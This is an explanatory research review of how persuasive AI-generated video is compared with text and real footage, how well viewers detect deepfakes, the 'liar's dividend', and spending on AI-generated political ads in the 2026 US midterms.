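Newer experiments have used better AI video, with similar results. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compares four versions of a foreign policy scenario: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, the long text alone, and a short text. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the video produced neither the strongest emotions nor the largest shifts in policy preferences. Its effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the long text alone and marginally weaker than those of the text with images.

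All three long versions outperformed the short text on every measure except attentiveness. Short texts are the norm in this field, so the researchers could easily have compared the video only with the short text. They would then have credited video with an advantage that probably came from the extra detail. That explanation fits the finding from text conversations that persuasion rises with the number of factual claims.

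*Resurrecting Historical Figures* found that text was significantly more absorbing than deepfake video. In the experiment, 813 people either watched a deepfake of Albert Einstein or Marie Curie recounting their life or read the same story. Greater absorption was associated with higher ratings for credibility and enjoyment and more willingness to share. Few viewers can have thought that Einstein really recorded the video, so the result may not apply to deepfakes of living people. The study also measured reactions to a life story, not whether people changed their minds on a disputed question.

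Results for false news stories are less consistent. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 Americans mocked-up articles. These falsely claimed either that a missile had hit flight MH370, the Malaysian airliner that disappeared in 2014, or that Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy had agreed a peace deal. The articles used text alone, an AI-generated still or a real video taken out of context.

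For the airliner story, the format made no difference to credibility, emotion or willingness to engage. For the peace deal, participants found the real video more credible and engaging than text, while the AI stills rarely outperformed text or video. Hameleers and van der Meer did not test AI-generated video, so their study is only indirect evidence about it. Real footage of the two presidents was plausible and easy to find, but nobody has footage of a missile hitting MH370. A text-to-video model could now generate it, though it is unknown whether viewers would believe it.

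In two earlier experiments, *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (Hameleers, 2024) compared deepfakes with "cheapfakes", which are real recordings altered by ordinary editing. Participants found neither more credible than the same disinformation as text, and found deepfakes less credible than cheapfakes.

Video sometimes seems better than text at creating false memories. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an Irish study by Gillian Murphy and colleagues in which an undergraduate with no special training made deepfakes using publicly available tools. The 443 participants read, heard or watched invented but plausible stories about two politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald. Of those who read a fake story, 6% said they remembered the event, compared with 14% for audio or video and 25% for a better deepfake made with a paid service. But in Murphy's earlier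 experiment with film remakes, text worked just as well as deepfakes.

The false memories did not consistently change how participants intended to vote. The paid-for deepfake of Harris reduced their desire to vote for him by 23%, but a fake recording of his voice alone reduced it by 31%. The stories about McDonald had no effect on voting intentions in any format.

### Damage to reputations

*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that video is especially persuasive. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos suggested that an innocent politician was involved in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The videos worsened attitudes, emotions and voting intentions towards the politician, but text-only fakes did not cause substantial damage. Cheapfakes did as much harm as deepfakes, so the advantage came from video in general and not from AI.

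Weikmann and colleagues also found that a false belief could be spread without AI. Their deepfake of Ursula von der Leyen made her say that Christian refugees from Ukraine were particularly welcome. Their cheapfake, made without AI, combined the original video with sound from her other interviews. On a scale from 1 to 7, belief that she favoured Christian refugees averaged 3.47 after the real video, 4.01 after the deepfake and 4.25 after the cheapfake. The difference between the two fakes was not statistically significant.

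Viewers rated her integrity 4.06 on average after the real interview and 3.54 after the deepfake, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. The average after the cheapfake was 3.75, which was not significantly different from either. The real interview may have improved some viewers' opinions of her, so comparing the deepfake with it could overstate the deepfake's harm.

The longest of these studies is *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and colleagues. It followed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands through three surveys in 2021. Participants watched either a genuine political address or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who stormed the US Capitol, and the Dutch one showed the Christian Democrat Sybrand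 Buma giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that participants' opinions of Pelosi and Buma fell after watching deepfakes of them, even though participants found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine addresses. Opinions fell most among the politicians' own supporters, while people who already disliked them had little room to think worse of them. American participants did not become more sympathetic to the riot. Seeing the video a second time lowered opinions of Pelosi further but did not make the video more believable.

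Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. Fact-checks made participants even less likely to believe the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Dan, however, found that fact-checks substantially reduced the damage and sometimes eliminated it.

The choice of target may explain the difference. The politician in Dan's study was fictitious, as Weikmann and colleagues note, so participants knew almost nothing else beyond the scandal. Once they learned it was false, they no longer had a reason for their low rating. Most viewers of the Pelosi video already doubted it, so they learned little from a fact-check. A factual correction would also do little to repair damage by association.

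The study of the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes had no text version, so it cannot show that video hurt the two politicians more than a written fake would have. It does show that viewers' belief in a deepfake is a poor measure of the harm it does.

An earlier Dutch experiment, *Do Microtargeted Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes*, suggests that some of the harm may be limited to a narrow group of viewers. A deepfake of a Christian politician lowered opinions of him and his party among the people for whom the researchers had tailored the message. This group was much smaller than the researchers had expected, so an average over all viewers could miss most of the effect.

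### Generated and filmed versions

Advertisers are more likely to ask whether a generated video can replace a filmed one. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026) describes a 2026 test of this question in politics by Utah Valley University researchers. They asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional ballot measure, showed each person one of four videos and asked again. The videos included a real and a synthetic one for each side of the measure.

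Opinion changes did not differ significantly between the real and synthetic videos, and participants rated the synthetic speakers at least as credible as the real ones. But the study could have missed a difference in persuasiveness. If 316 people saw each kind of video and about 30% of them changed their answer, the margin of error on the difference would be around 7 percentage points. The headline's "as effectively" therefore overstates the evidence. The study also had no control group, so it does not show whether either kind of video changed opinions.

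The largest comparison of AI-generated and human-made ads is Ipsos' *AI Ads Just Good Enough* (2026), a study with Syracuse University that tested 20 ads for 10 brands on 3,000 Americans. Half were existing 30-second ads. For the other half, Google's Gemini worked out the brief behind each original and wrote a new concept and shot list from it. OpenAI's Sora 2 then turned the list into an ad without human creative input. The human-made ads did better, but the gap was "surprisingly slim", according to Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026).

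The comparison put AI at some disadvantage. The originals all dated from before 2021, so none were made with AI, but some viewers could have seen them before. An advertising agency using AI would also have discarded or fixed bad shots. On the other hand, Gemini could draw on a strategy that human professionals had already worked out.

Ipsos compared ads with different concepts, whereas Shitova, Kabalska and colleagues (2026) varied only the footage in *Minds Versus Codes*. They used a video generator to make an ad for an invented careers service, then had student actors re-enact the same scenes with the same script and music. Viewers did not know which version they were watching. Changes in mood did not differ significantly between those who saw the AI version and those who saw the actors (p = 0.909 for positive feelings and 0.160 for negative ones).

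The study was carefully designed, but only 20 students took part, ten for each version. A study of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, which is very large for an advertising experiment. According to the abstract, AI content can "even outperform" human-led ads in evoking emotion, but 20 people are too few to establish that.

AI has done better against human designers when the outcome is clicks. In experiments described by NYU Stern, visual ads created entirely by AI had click-through rates up to 19% higher than ads by human experts. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a carefully designed AI system. Both studies cover visual designs in general, so they are weak evidence about video. The Indian retailer's personalised AI videos also got more clicks than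 personalised images, but the experiment did not include filmed versions.

### Combining the studies

*Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) pooled 24 earlier experiments with 20,685 participants from 10 countries. Deepfakes provoked stronger emotional responses than traditional videos or text but did not always deceive people, according to UT San Antonio's *Feeling more and believing less*.

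The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026), more recent studies reported that people found AI-generated text more credible and visual fakes less so. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), who both work with the panel, conclude in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that text is the most immediate and persuasive risk from generative AI.

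That conclusion goes further than the data. The pooled outcomes measure how accurate or credible people found the material, but the von der Leyen and Pelosi experiments show that a video can harm someone without seeming credible. Valenzuela and Herasimenka also acknowledge that research takes years while the technology changes in months, so the growing scepticism towards visual fakes may partly reflect faults that newer models no longer have. A further meta-analysis, also about credibility, was under way in February 2026, when Jung (2026), in *Call*, asked colleagues for studies comparing deepfakes with authentic videos.

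### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | 7,609 | Real video, transcript | Belief, attitudes | Video more believed, with a small gain in persuasion |
| Barari and colleagues | 5,724 | Deepfake, audio, text | Deception | 42%, 44%, 42% |
| *Let's Get Reel* | Not given | AI video, long text, text with AI images | Emotion, policy preferences | Video equal to long text, marginally below text with images |
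| *Resurrecting Historical Figures* | 813 | Deepfake, text | Absorption | Text higher |
| Hameleers and van der Meer | 982 | Real video out of context, AI still, text | Credibility | Video ahead of text on one issue of two |
| Murphy and colleagues, in Hedrih | 443 | Deepfake, audio, text | False memories | 14–25%, 14%, 6% |
| Dan | 2,085 | Fake video, text | Reputation | Only video did substantial damage |
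| Weikmann and colleagues | 802 | Deepfake, real video | Integrity rating (1–7) | 3.54, 4.06 |
| Hameleers and colleagues, in Petrova | Over 3,000 | Deepfake, real video | Reputation | Lower after the deepfake, mostly recovered within a week |
| Utah Valley University, in KSL | 632 | Synthetic video, real video | Opinion change | No significant difference |
| Ipsos | 3,000 | AI ads, human-made ads | Ad performance | Human-made ads slightly ahead |
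| Shitova and colleagues | 20 | AI ad, filmed ad | Mood | No significant difference |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from measuring different outcomes. Video tends to do better when researchers ask whether something happened or whether people remember it than when they ask about policy. Fake videos can also change viewers' opinions of a person without changing their opinions of the message. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of AI conversations, compared 15 combinations of model and conversation style and found that the ones that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. A video could therefore score lower than another medium on an agreement scale and still lead to more donations or sales.

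Technical quality also matters, but probably less than one might expect. The higher-quality deepfake of Harris produced more false memories than the lower-quality one. Several of the other deepfakes date from 2020 to 2023 and had visible or audible faults, which gave viewers a reason to doubt them. But better technology can at most make a generated speaker look and sound exactly like a filmed one, and filmed political video is only slightly more persuasive than a transcript. Further improvements should therefore make deepfakes about as persuasive as real footage, but not much more persuasive than text. Generation could still give persuaders a real advantage by letting them show events that nobody could film.

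People who know a politician well have other information to weigh against a fake. This could explain why text and video did similar damage to Warren, while video was clearly more effective against the invented politician in Dan's study. It does not explain why Pelosi's own supporters reacted most strongly to the deepfake of her, though they may have had the most goodwill to lose. The Ipsos study tested ads for major brands, so it does not show how well AI ads would introduce an unknown one.

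### What one viewing in a survey misses

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to look at one message and questioned them straight afterwards. Many participants would have scrolled past the message on a phone. According to MIT News, David Rand, who worked on the 2021 comparison of video and transcripts, told Gizmodo that video might reach more people than text by catching their attention as they scroll, even if it isn't more persuasive in itself. A survey that makes everyone read the transcript removes this advantage.

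Surveys also exaggerate effects, because participants have few distractions and no time to forget. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a video about immigration that moved opinion by 16 percentage points immediately after viewing. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of this effect would remain one day after people saw the video as an unskippable YouTube ad. Such estimates are informed judgements rather than measurements. If a tenth of the effect remained, it would be 1.6 points.

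Even strong persuasive effects shrink over time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that persuasion by both AI and people decayed substantially within months, and that an effect on donations was no longer detectable at follow-up. It also notes that recent large studies have found small gains from video over text in political messaging. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, suggests that repeated exposure to covert AI persuasion in ordinary life does not necessarily have a large cumulative effect.

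Repetition and volume could strengthen or prolong the effect. A second viewing increased the damage to Pelosi, and a campaign could renew a fading effect by releasing a new clip every few days. No experiment in the table tested dozens of different AI videos making the same claim over several weeks.

### A small effect at large reach

Suppose a campaign shows a video to a million voters in a state where four million people vote. The extra votes it gains over its opponent are roughly:

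change in margin = 2 × voters reached × share who watch × share of viewers who switch × share of the effect that lasts

The factor of 2 is included because a voter who switches sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. All the inputs are assumptions: 40% of those reached watch, 1% of viewers switch, and half of the effect lasts until election day. This gives 2 × 1,000,000 × 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 4,000 votes, or 0.1% of the total.

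The 1% figure is probably too high. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that a chatbot in a *Nature* study moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, about four times the effect of traditional video ads in the 2016 and 2020 elections. This means a traditional ad moved viewers by about one point, and many people who warm slightly to a candidate still vote for the other one.

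| Change to the assumptions | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| None | 4,000 votes |
| The video is 10% more persuasive | 4,400 votes |
| 60% of those reached watch it, instead of 40% | 6,000 votes |
| Only a tenth of the effect lasts | 800 votes |
| The opponent runs an equally effective video for the same voters | About 0 |

A margin of 4,000 votes would decide a very close race but not most others. Under these assumptions, getting more people to watch is worth five times as much as making the video 10% more persuasive. Generating video cheaply does not by itself bring in more viewers, since a campaign still has to buy or earn its audience. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* lists the difficulty of reaching people in a crowded media environment among the reasons AI has influenced elections less than many predicted.

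Most of the experiments in the table were too small to detect an effect of this size. If about half of each group supports a candidate, a simple comparison with a margin of error of one percentage point would require roughly 19,000 people per group. Asking the same people before and after would reduce that number. An experiment can therefore find no significant advantage for AI video even if the advantage is large enough to swing a close election.

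Fraud is different because a criminal needs only a few victims. If ten million people see a fake investment video and one in 100,000 sends money, the criminal has defrauded 100 people, even though the video hardly changed the average viewer's opinion.

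## Can viewers tell AI video from real footage, and what happens to trust when they cannot?

From a short clip alone, most viewers can tell AI-generated video from recorded video only somewhat better than by guessing. Those who believe a fake investment video can be defrauded. Viewers also reject some authentic footage as fake, which makes it easier for people caught on camera to claim that the footage is AI-generated.

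### How often viewers are right

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested how well 973 US adults could tell AI-generated video from recorded video, an ability researchers call discernment. Each person watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, such as someone making avocado toast or a hurricane seen through a car windscreen. Nine were AI-generated and nine were real, and most lasted five to nine seconds. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

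That percentage mixes up how well people can tell the two kinds of clip apart and how readily they answer "AI". Signal detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures the first:

d′ = z(share of AI clips called AI) − z(share of real clips called AI)

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A viewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell the clips apart. Response bias, written c, measures how far a viewer leans towards one answer, and is minus the average of the same two z values. A positive c means the viewer leans towards answering "real", and a negative c means the viewer leans towards "AI".

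| Viewer | AI clips called AI | Real clips called AI | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average in Xue and colleagues' study | 61.5% | 36.5% | 62.5% | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Trusting (hypothetical) | 36% | 16% | 60% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Suspicious (hypothetical) | 84% | 64% | 60% | 0.64 | −0.68 |

All three viewers are equally good at telling AI clips from real ones. The trusting viewer misses most of the fakes, while the suspicious one catches most of them but also calls 64% of the real footage fake. Xue and colleagues calculated each person's sensitivity and found a mean of 0.66, with almost no bias toward answering "real" or "AI". A viewer with that sensitivity would pick out the AI clip about 68% of the time when shown one AI clip and one real clip side by side.

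The team collected these answers in November 2025, using clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Clips from models released since then may well be harder to spot.

### Which clips fool people

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them real and the rest made with AI in one of three ways. Participants correctly identified as AI 79% of the clips animated from a still picture, 49% of those in which AI had widened real footage beyond its original frame, and 43% of those made from text alone. They also mistook 36% of the real clips for AI, so they answered "AI" only slightly more often for clips made from text than for real ones.

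The paper reports that participants were generally biased towards assuming that videos were synthetic, but its averages do not support this. They answered "AI" about 46% of the time, although half the clips were AI-generated.

The study also does not show that text-to-video is the most deceptive technique, because each technique had only six clips and used a different model (Google's Veo 3 for text-to-video). *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) suggests that the choice of model matters a lot. It introduces RA-Bench, a collection of real crisis footage and AI clips that nine models generated from still frames of that footage. Twenty students made 53,550 judgements. They recognised 75.8% of the clips from OmniWeaving, an open model, as AI-generated, but only 45.1% of those from Kling and 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. Animating a still picture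 was the easiest technique to spot in Sarfraz and colleagues' study, but here it fooled people more often than not when a strong commercial model made the clips.

The students also differed widely. One recognised 18.8% of the AI clips and another 87.5%. Part of that gap must come from a bias toward calling videos AI-generated, because at least one student accepted only 13.7% of the real videos as real. In a second round, two more people checked the AI clips that had fooled all three original reviewers, and 633 of those clips fooled them too.

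Participants in *DF26* (2026) watched silent five-second clips and correctly identified 52.6% of new deepfakes, which the paper describes as barely above chance. This understates their ability, because they called only 24% of real clips fake. They were slightly better at telling fake from real than Xue and colleagues' participants, but more reluctant to call anything fake. They found the fakes in two comparison collections easier, identifying 74.5% and 69.8% of them.

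| Study and clips | AI clips called AI | Real clips called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues, text-to-video | 43% | 36% | 0.18 |
| Runway, Gen-4.5 | 56.1% | 42.0% | 0.36 |
| RA-Bench, Seedance 2.0 | 40.7% | 22.8% | 0.51 |
| Xue and colleagues | 61.5% | 36.5% | 0.64 |
| *DF26* | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, animated stills | 79% | 36% | 1.16 |
| RA-Bench, OmniWeaving | 75.8% | 22.8% | 1.45 |

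The d′ values come from each study's pooled percentages, so they can differ slightly from an average across individual viewers.

In *The Turing Reel*, published in January 2026, Runway tested its own model. The 1,043 participants judged 20 five-second clips each and were right 57.1% of the time. Runway stresses that only 9.5% of them did reliably better than chance, which it defined as at least 15 correct answers. But if every participant had the same 57.1% chance of being right on each clip, about 8% would reach 15 through luck, so the result provides little evidence about whether a skilled minority exists.

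Accuracy also depends on subject matter. Runway's participants did better with faces, hands and human actions (58–65%) than with animals and architecture (45–47%). Sarfraz and colleagues found that people recognised real nature footage as real only about 48% of the time. This may be because viewers have a clearer idea of how people should look and move than of how animals, buildings or landscapes should.

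### Sound, attention and age

Most of these tests were silent, which makes the task harder. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2025) gave 1,276 people a mixture of images, audio and video. They presented 30 of the clips with and without sound, and participants were right 55.9% of the time with it and 50.7% without it. Sound helped more when the participant understood the language. It may help less now that models generate speech and picture together. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), a test with 36 people, observers did best when they had visual cues.

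There is less evidence on clip length, but Cooke and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people detected fewer fakes when they saw them briefly or while distracted, as they often would on a phone. Experiments also tell people to look for AI, which few viewers do while scrolling. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), an eye-tracking study of 40 people, suggests that viewers who know a clip might be AI stop watching passively and search for anomalies. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis et al., 2023), about a third of participants who were given no warning noticed something odd, whether their videos included a deepfake (32.9%) or were all authentic (34.1%).

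Older people did worse in both large studies. In Cooke and colleagues' data, accuracy fell most steeply with age when the material had sound, but age explained only about 4% of the differences in accuracy between people. Participants who said they knew a lot about synthetic media did no better than the rest. According to the University of Florida (2026), people who scored higher on analytical thinking and internet skills were better at spotting deepfake videos, and people in a good mood were worse. That study tested students on older face-manipulation clips.

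### Does training last?

Hashmi and colleagues' participants became more accurate at judging videos after feedback, but they judged the same videos twice. The studies that followed people for longer used still images, and their results conflict. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), participants' gains were no longer statistically significant after two weeks. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), Guo, Jia and colleagues taught people to look for specific faults in AI-generated faces, such as hair that merges with skin, and found no significant decline in accuracy after five months. But only 342 of the 524 participants took the second test, and they may have been the more motivated ones.

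Some training mainly makes people more suspicious. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, about 92 participants who took a short session were 2.79 percentage points more accurate than an untrained group. They were better at spotting synthetic faces but worse at recognising real ones. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), a 30-minute course for 32 intelligence analysts had the opposite effect. Accuracy rose by 9 points overall and by 14.2 points on real images, so the analysts mainly learned not to mistake real images for fakes.

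Training that teaches people to spot particular faults also goes out of date. Guo and colleagues found that lessons about one model's faults usually worked better than general lessons, but a new model may not have those faults. Someone taught in 2025 to look for warped hands in AI video could now be too quick to trust a clip because its hands look normal.

### Confidence and sharing

Xue and colleagues measured three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is expecting a higher score than one gets, overplacement is ranking oneself too high compared with other people, and overprecision is being too certain about individual answers.

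| | What participants believed | How they did | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | 61.9% correct | 62.5% correct | −0.6 points, not significant |
| Overplacement | 63rd percentile | 50th percentile | 12.8 points |
| Overprecision | 63.7% certain | 62.5% correct | 1.2 points, not significant |

On average, people knew roughly how well they would do but thought others would do worse. Individual errors were large, however. The lowest-scoring quarter expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the highest-scoring quarter expected 64% and got 82%.

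Xue and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least competent people overrate themselves most. But luck probably explains much of the pattern. Each person judged only 18 clips, so even if everyone were equally skilled, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The actual figure was 13.7. Many people in the bottom quarter were therefore unlucky rather than unskilled, and they could not have predicted their bad luck.

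After each clip, participants also rated how likely they would be to share it with family or friends. Each of the three kinds of overconfidence was associated with greater willingness to share when analysed separately. When the researchers analysed them together, only overprecision was still associated with it. A person one standard deviation higher on overprecision was 0.33 points more willing to share on a seven-point scale, where the average was 2.44.

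Excessive certainty was associated with more willingness to share clips people judged real and less willingness to share clips they judged AI-generated. Someone who is wrongly sure that a generated clip is real may therefore be especially likely to share it. But the study did not manipulate confidence, and asking people to judge whether each clip was real or AI-generated first may have changed what they were willing to share.

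People who used AI more and rated their own AI literacy highly did better than others, but they also overestimated themselves more. Older participants did worse but did not lower their expectations to match.

### Doubt about authentic footage

In the studies in the table above, viewers mistook 23% to 42% of real clips for AI. Researchers had told them to expect fakes, so these figures overstate how suspicious people are in everyday life, but they show how easily people can be led to doubt a genuine recording.

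Watching AI-generated videos may make people doubt human-made ones. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues at MIT (2026) showed 100 participants either AI-generated or human-made videos, then showed everyone human-made videos. Those who had started with AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later ones were authentic, less confidence in their own judgements, and feeling less socially connected. The researchers had clearly told them that the first videos were AI-generated, so the doubt did not depend on deception.

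The experiment measured how people felt immediately after watching, but not whether they later distrusted the news. Their doubt was misplaced only because every video in the second phase was real. It could have been sensible in a feed that continued to mix real and AI-generated videos.

Warnings can also make people doubt real videos. Lewis and colleagues told some participants that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out the deepfake and nothing else, and nearly half flagged more than one video. Some of the extra flags were a reasonable response to the instructions, though, because "at least one" implied that there could be several deepfakes.

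### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain by dismissing real evidence as fake. Such denials sound more plausible as people learn more about deepfakes.

Denying that a video is real can be useful even if the denial convinces no one. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers war crimes trials, where a commander might claim that someone cloned his voice in a video of an unlawful order. The claim could delay the trial, force both sides to pay for experts and reduce the weight judges give to the video.

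The main experimental evidence comes from a 2024 study by the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno. In five experiments, they told more than 15,000 American adults about real political scandals, then gave them invented responses from the politicians. Falsely calling a story misinformation won back more support than apologising or staying silent. This worked when participants had read about the scandal, but largely failed when they had seen it on video. The denials did not lower general trust in the media.

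The liar's dividend was real in these experiments, but video offered some protection from it. The researchers ran the experiments before convincing text-to-video models were widely available, so their finding about video is the most likely to be out of date.

Public figures have tried the tactic against real recordings. In 2023, during a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 Tesla crash in California, the company's lawyers argued that videos of Elon Musk praising its driver-assistance system might be deepfakes, because deepfakes often target famous people. The judge called the argument deeply troubling and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions about the statements under oath. In September 2025, Donald Trump said that a video of a bag being thrown from a White House window was probably AI, although his press office had already indicated that the video was real. He added that if something really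 bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

Some people who reject authentic footage are sincere. At the end of 2018, the government of Gabon released a video of President Ali Bongo, who had been ill and out of sight for months. He looked stiff, and opponents called the video a deepfake. Soldiers attempted a coup a week after its release. Forensic examinations of the video later found no evidence of manipulation. The secrecy about Bongo's health had already made people suspicious, and deepfakes gave them a ready explanation.

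A related excuse is that a fake was only a joke. Weedon, François and Ponak (2026) report in *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* that in January 2026 the White House posted an altered photograph of the arrest of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong. The alteration made her look tearful and darkened her skin, and the post carried no label. Officials dismissed it as a meme. The researcher Renée DiResta argued that a year of cartoonish AI posts had made this excuse easier to accept.

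### Lost trust or healthy scepticism?

One view is that this loss of trust does more harm than the fakes. Fact-checkers can debunk a particular fake, but they have no specific claim to correct when people doubt video in general. That doubt also makes recordings weaker evidence for the journalists and courts that rely on them to hold people to account.

The opposing view is that people used to trust video too much. In Cooke and colleagues' study, participants correctly identified 64.6% of authentic material but only 38.8% of synthetic material, so they were strongly biased towards judging material real. On this view, it is sensible for viewers to become warier and check who posted a clip.

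How much wariness makes sense depends partly on how common AI clips are. Suppose that viewers keep answering as they did in Xue and colleagues' study:

| Share of clips that are AI | Clips judged AI that are AI | Clips judged real that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 62% |
| 20% | 30% | 87% |
| 5% | 8% | 97% |

If one clip in 20 is AI-generated, 92% of the clips that viewers reject as fake are authentic. Someone who trusted every clip would be right 95% of the time, so viewers' judgement adds little. If half the clips were AI-generated, trusting every clip would be wrong half the time. These figures apply to judgements by eye. Someone who looks for other footage of the same event can do much better.

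Doubt is also less healthy when it depends on people's politics. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined 106 popular comments on a fake recording of the Sudanese general Abdel Fattah al-Burhan. Most commenters distrusted it, but mainly because the accompanying story clashed with their political views. Judging recordings this way would also lead them to reject a genuine one they disliked.

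Both sides can accept that AI video makes people more doubtful, but they disagree about whether people mostly doubt fakes. Researchers could test this by showing the same people new clips every few months, with real and AI video in the proportions found in real feeds. If d′, which measures how well people distinguish the two, rises, people are adapting, but if it stays flat while they call more of everything AI, they are only becoming more cynical. Such changes are hard to track because, as Weedon and colleagues point out, platforms share too little data for outsiders to establish a baseline.

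It would also help to repeat the scandal experiments with today's audiences and authentic video, varying whether the politician belongs to the viewer's own party. If denials still fail against video, fears about the liar's dividend are probably exaggerated. If denials now work, and work best for politicians from the viewer's own party, the loss of trust is already protecting politicians from genuine evidence.

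## How have campaigns and governments used AI video?

Campaigns and political groups spent about $187 million showing US voters ads with AI-generated material in the 2026 midterms. Governments, and people working for them, have used AI video for covert propaganda and fake war footage. Some of these videos drew millions of views, but there is little evidence on whether any changed votes or opinions.

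### Counting the ads

The best figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), an academic group that tracks US election advertising. It published its first count of AI ads in May and updated the count in September. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports the October figures.

| Date of count | Ads | Spending on them | From Republican sponsors | From Democratic sponsors | With an AI disclaimer |
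|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| 15 October | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The percentages are shares of the ads, and the rest came from independents and issue groups. The same researchers found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the whole 2024 cycle.

The $187 million figure appeared after the election. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, credits it to Loreben Tuquero of the journalism institute Poynter but does not say who made the count. The count is probably Wesleyan's, because Deck calls the figure more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, which fits the $50,000 baseline.

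Deck also writes that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, but that figure is more likely their share of the spending. For their share of the ads to rise from 81% in mid-October to 90% by election day, Republican sponsors would have needed to add about 200 ads in under three weeks, and nobody else to add any. Their share of the spending had already reached 88% in October, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026).

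### Why the count is too low

The Wesleyan team identified AI-generated ads by looking for AI disclaimers, following news reports and watching for deepfakes. Its coders, who had only just started work in May, also flagged ads that looked AI-generated, and colleagues then confirmed them. These methods find a fake Barack Obama patting a candidate for governor of Maine on the back, but they can easily miss a generated street or a few extra people in a crowd. In a survey of political consultants that Greenwood cites, 83% used AI for work at least once a week, so many small uses may have gone unnoticed.

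Journalists have the same difficulty. The Texas Tribune judged that an ad showing the Republican Wesley Hunt in a polling place was AI-generated. It relied on detection tools, which make mistakes, and on clues that a more careful producer would have removed, such as blurred signs and an oddly folded flag.

Ads with disclaimers are easier to find, so the true share of AI ads with one is probably below 27%. Coders getting better at finding ads without disclaimers could explain the fall from 48% to 27%, even if campaigns didn't become less open. In September, ads without disclaimers made up 69% of the ads but 78% of the spending.

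The gap between the parties could partly reflect which ads journalists cover. But the consultants' survey also found that more Republicans than Democrats use AI every day, which suggests that much of the gap is real.

### What the money measures

The spending figures are estimates by the tracking firm AdImpact of what sponsors paid to show each ad, and they exclude the cost of making it. If a group generates a clip for $50 and pays $500,000 to broadcast it, the total rises by $500,000. The full amount can count even when only one shot is synthetic. Harry Dunn, a Democrat running for Congress in Maryland, used AI for a brief shot of men in suits throwing golden basketballs at a carnival stall, and all the spending to show that ad would count.

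The totals leave out both videos that campaigns post without paying to promote them and free publicity, such as German and South African broadcasters' coverage of the El-Sayed ad.

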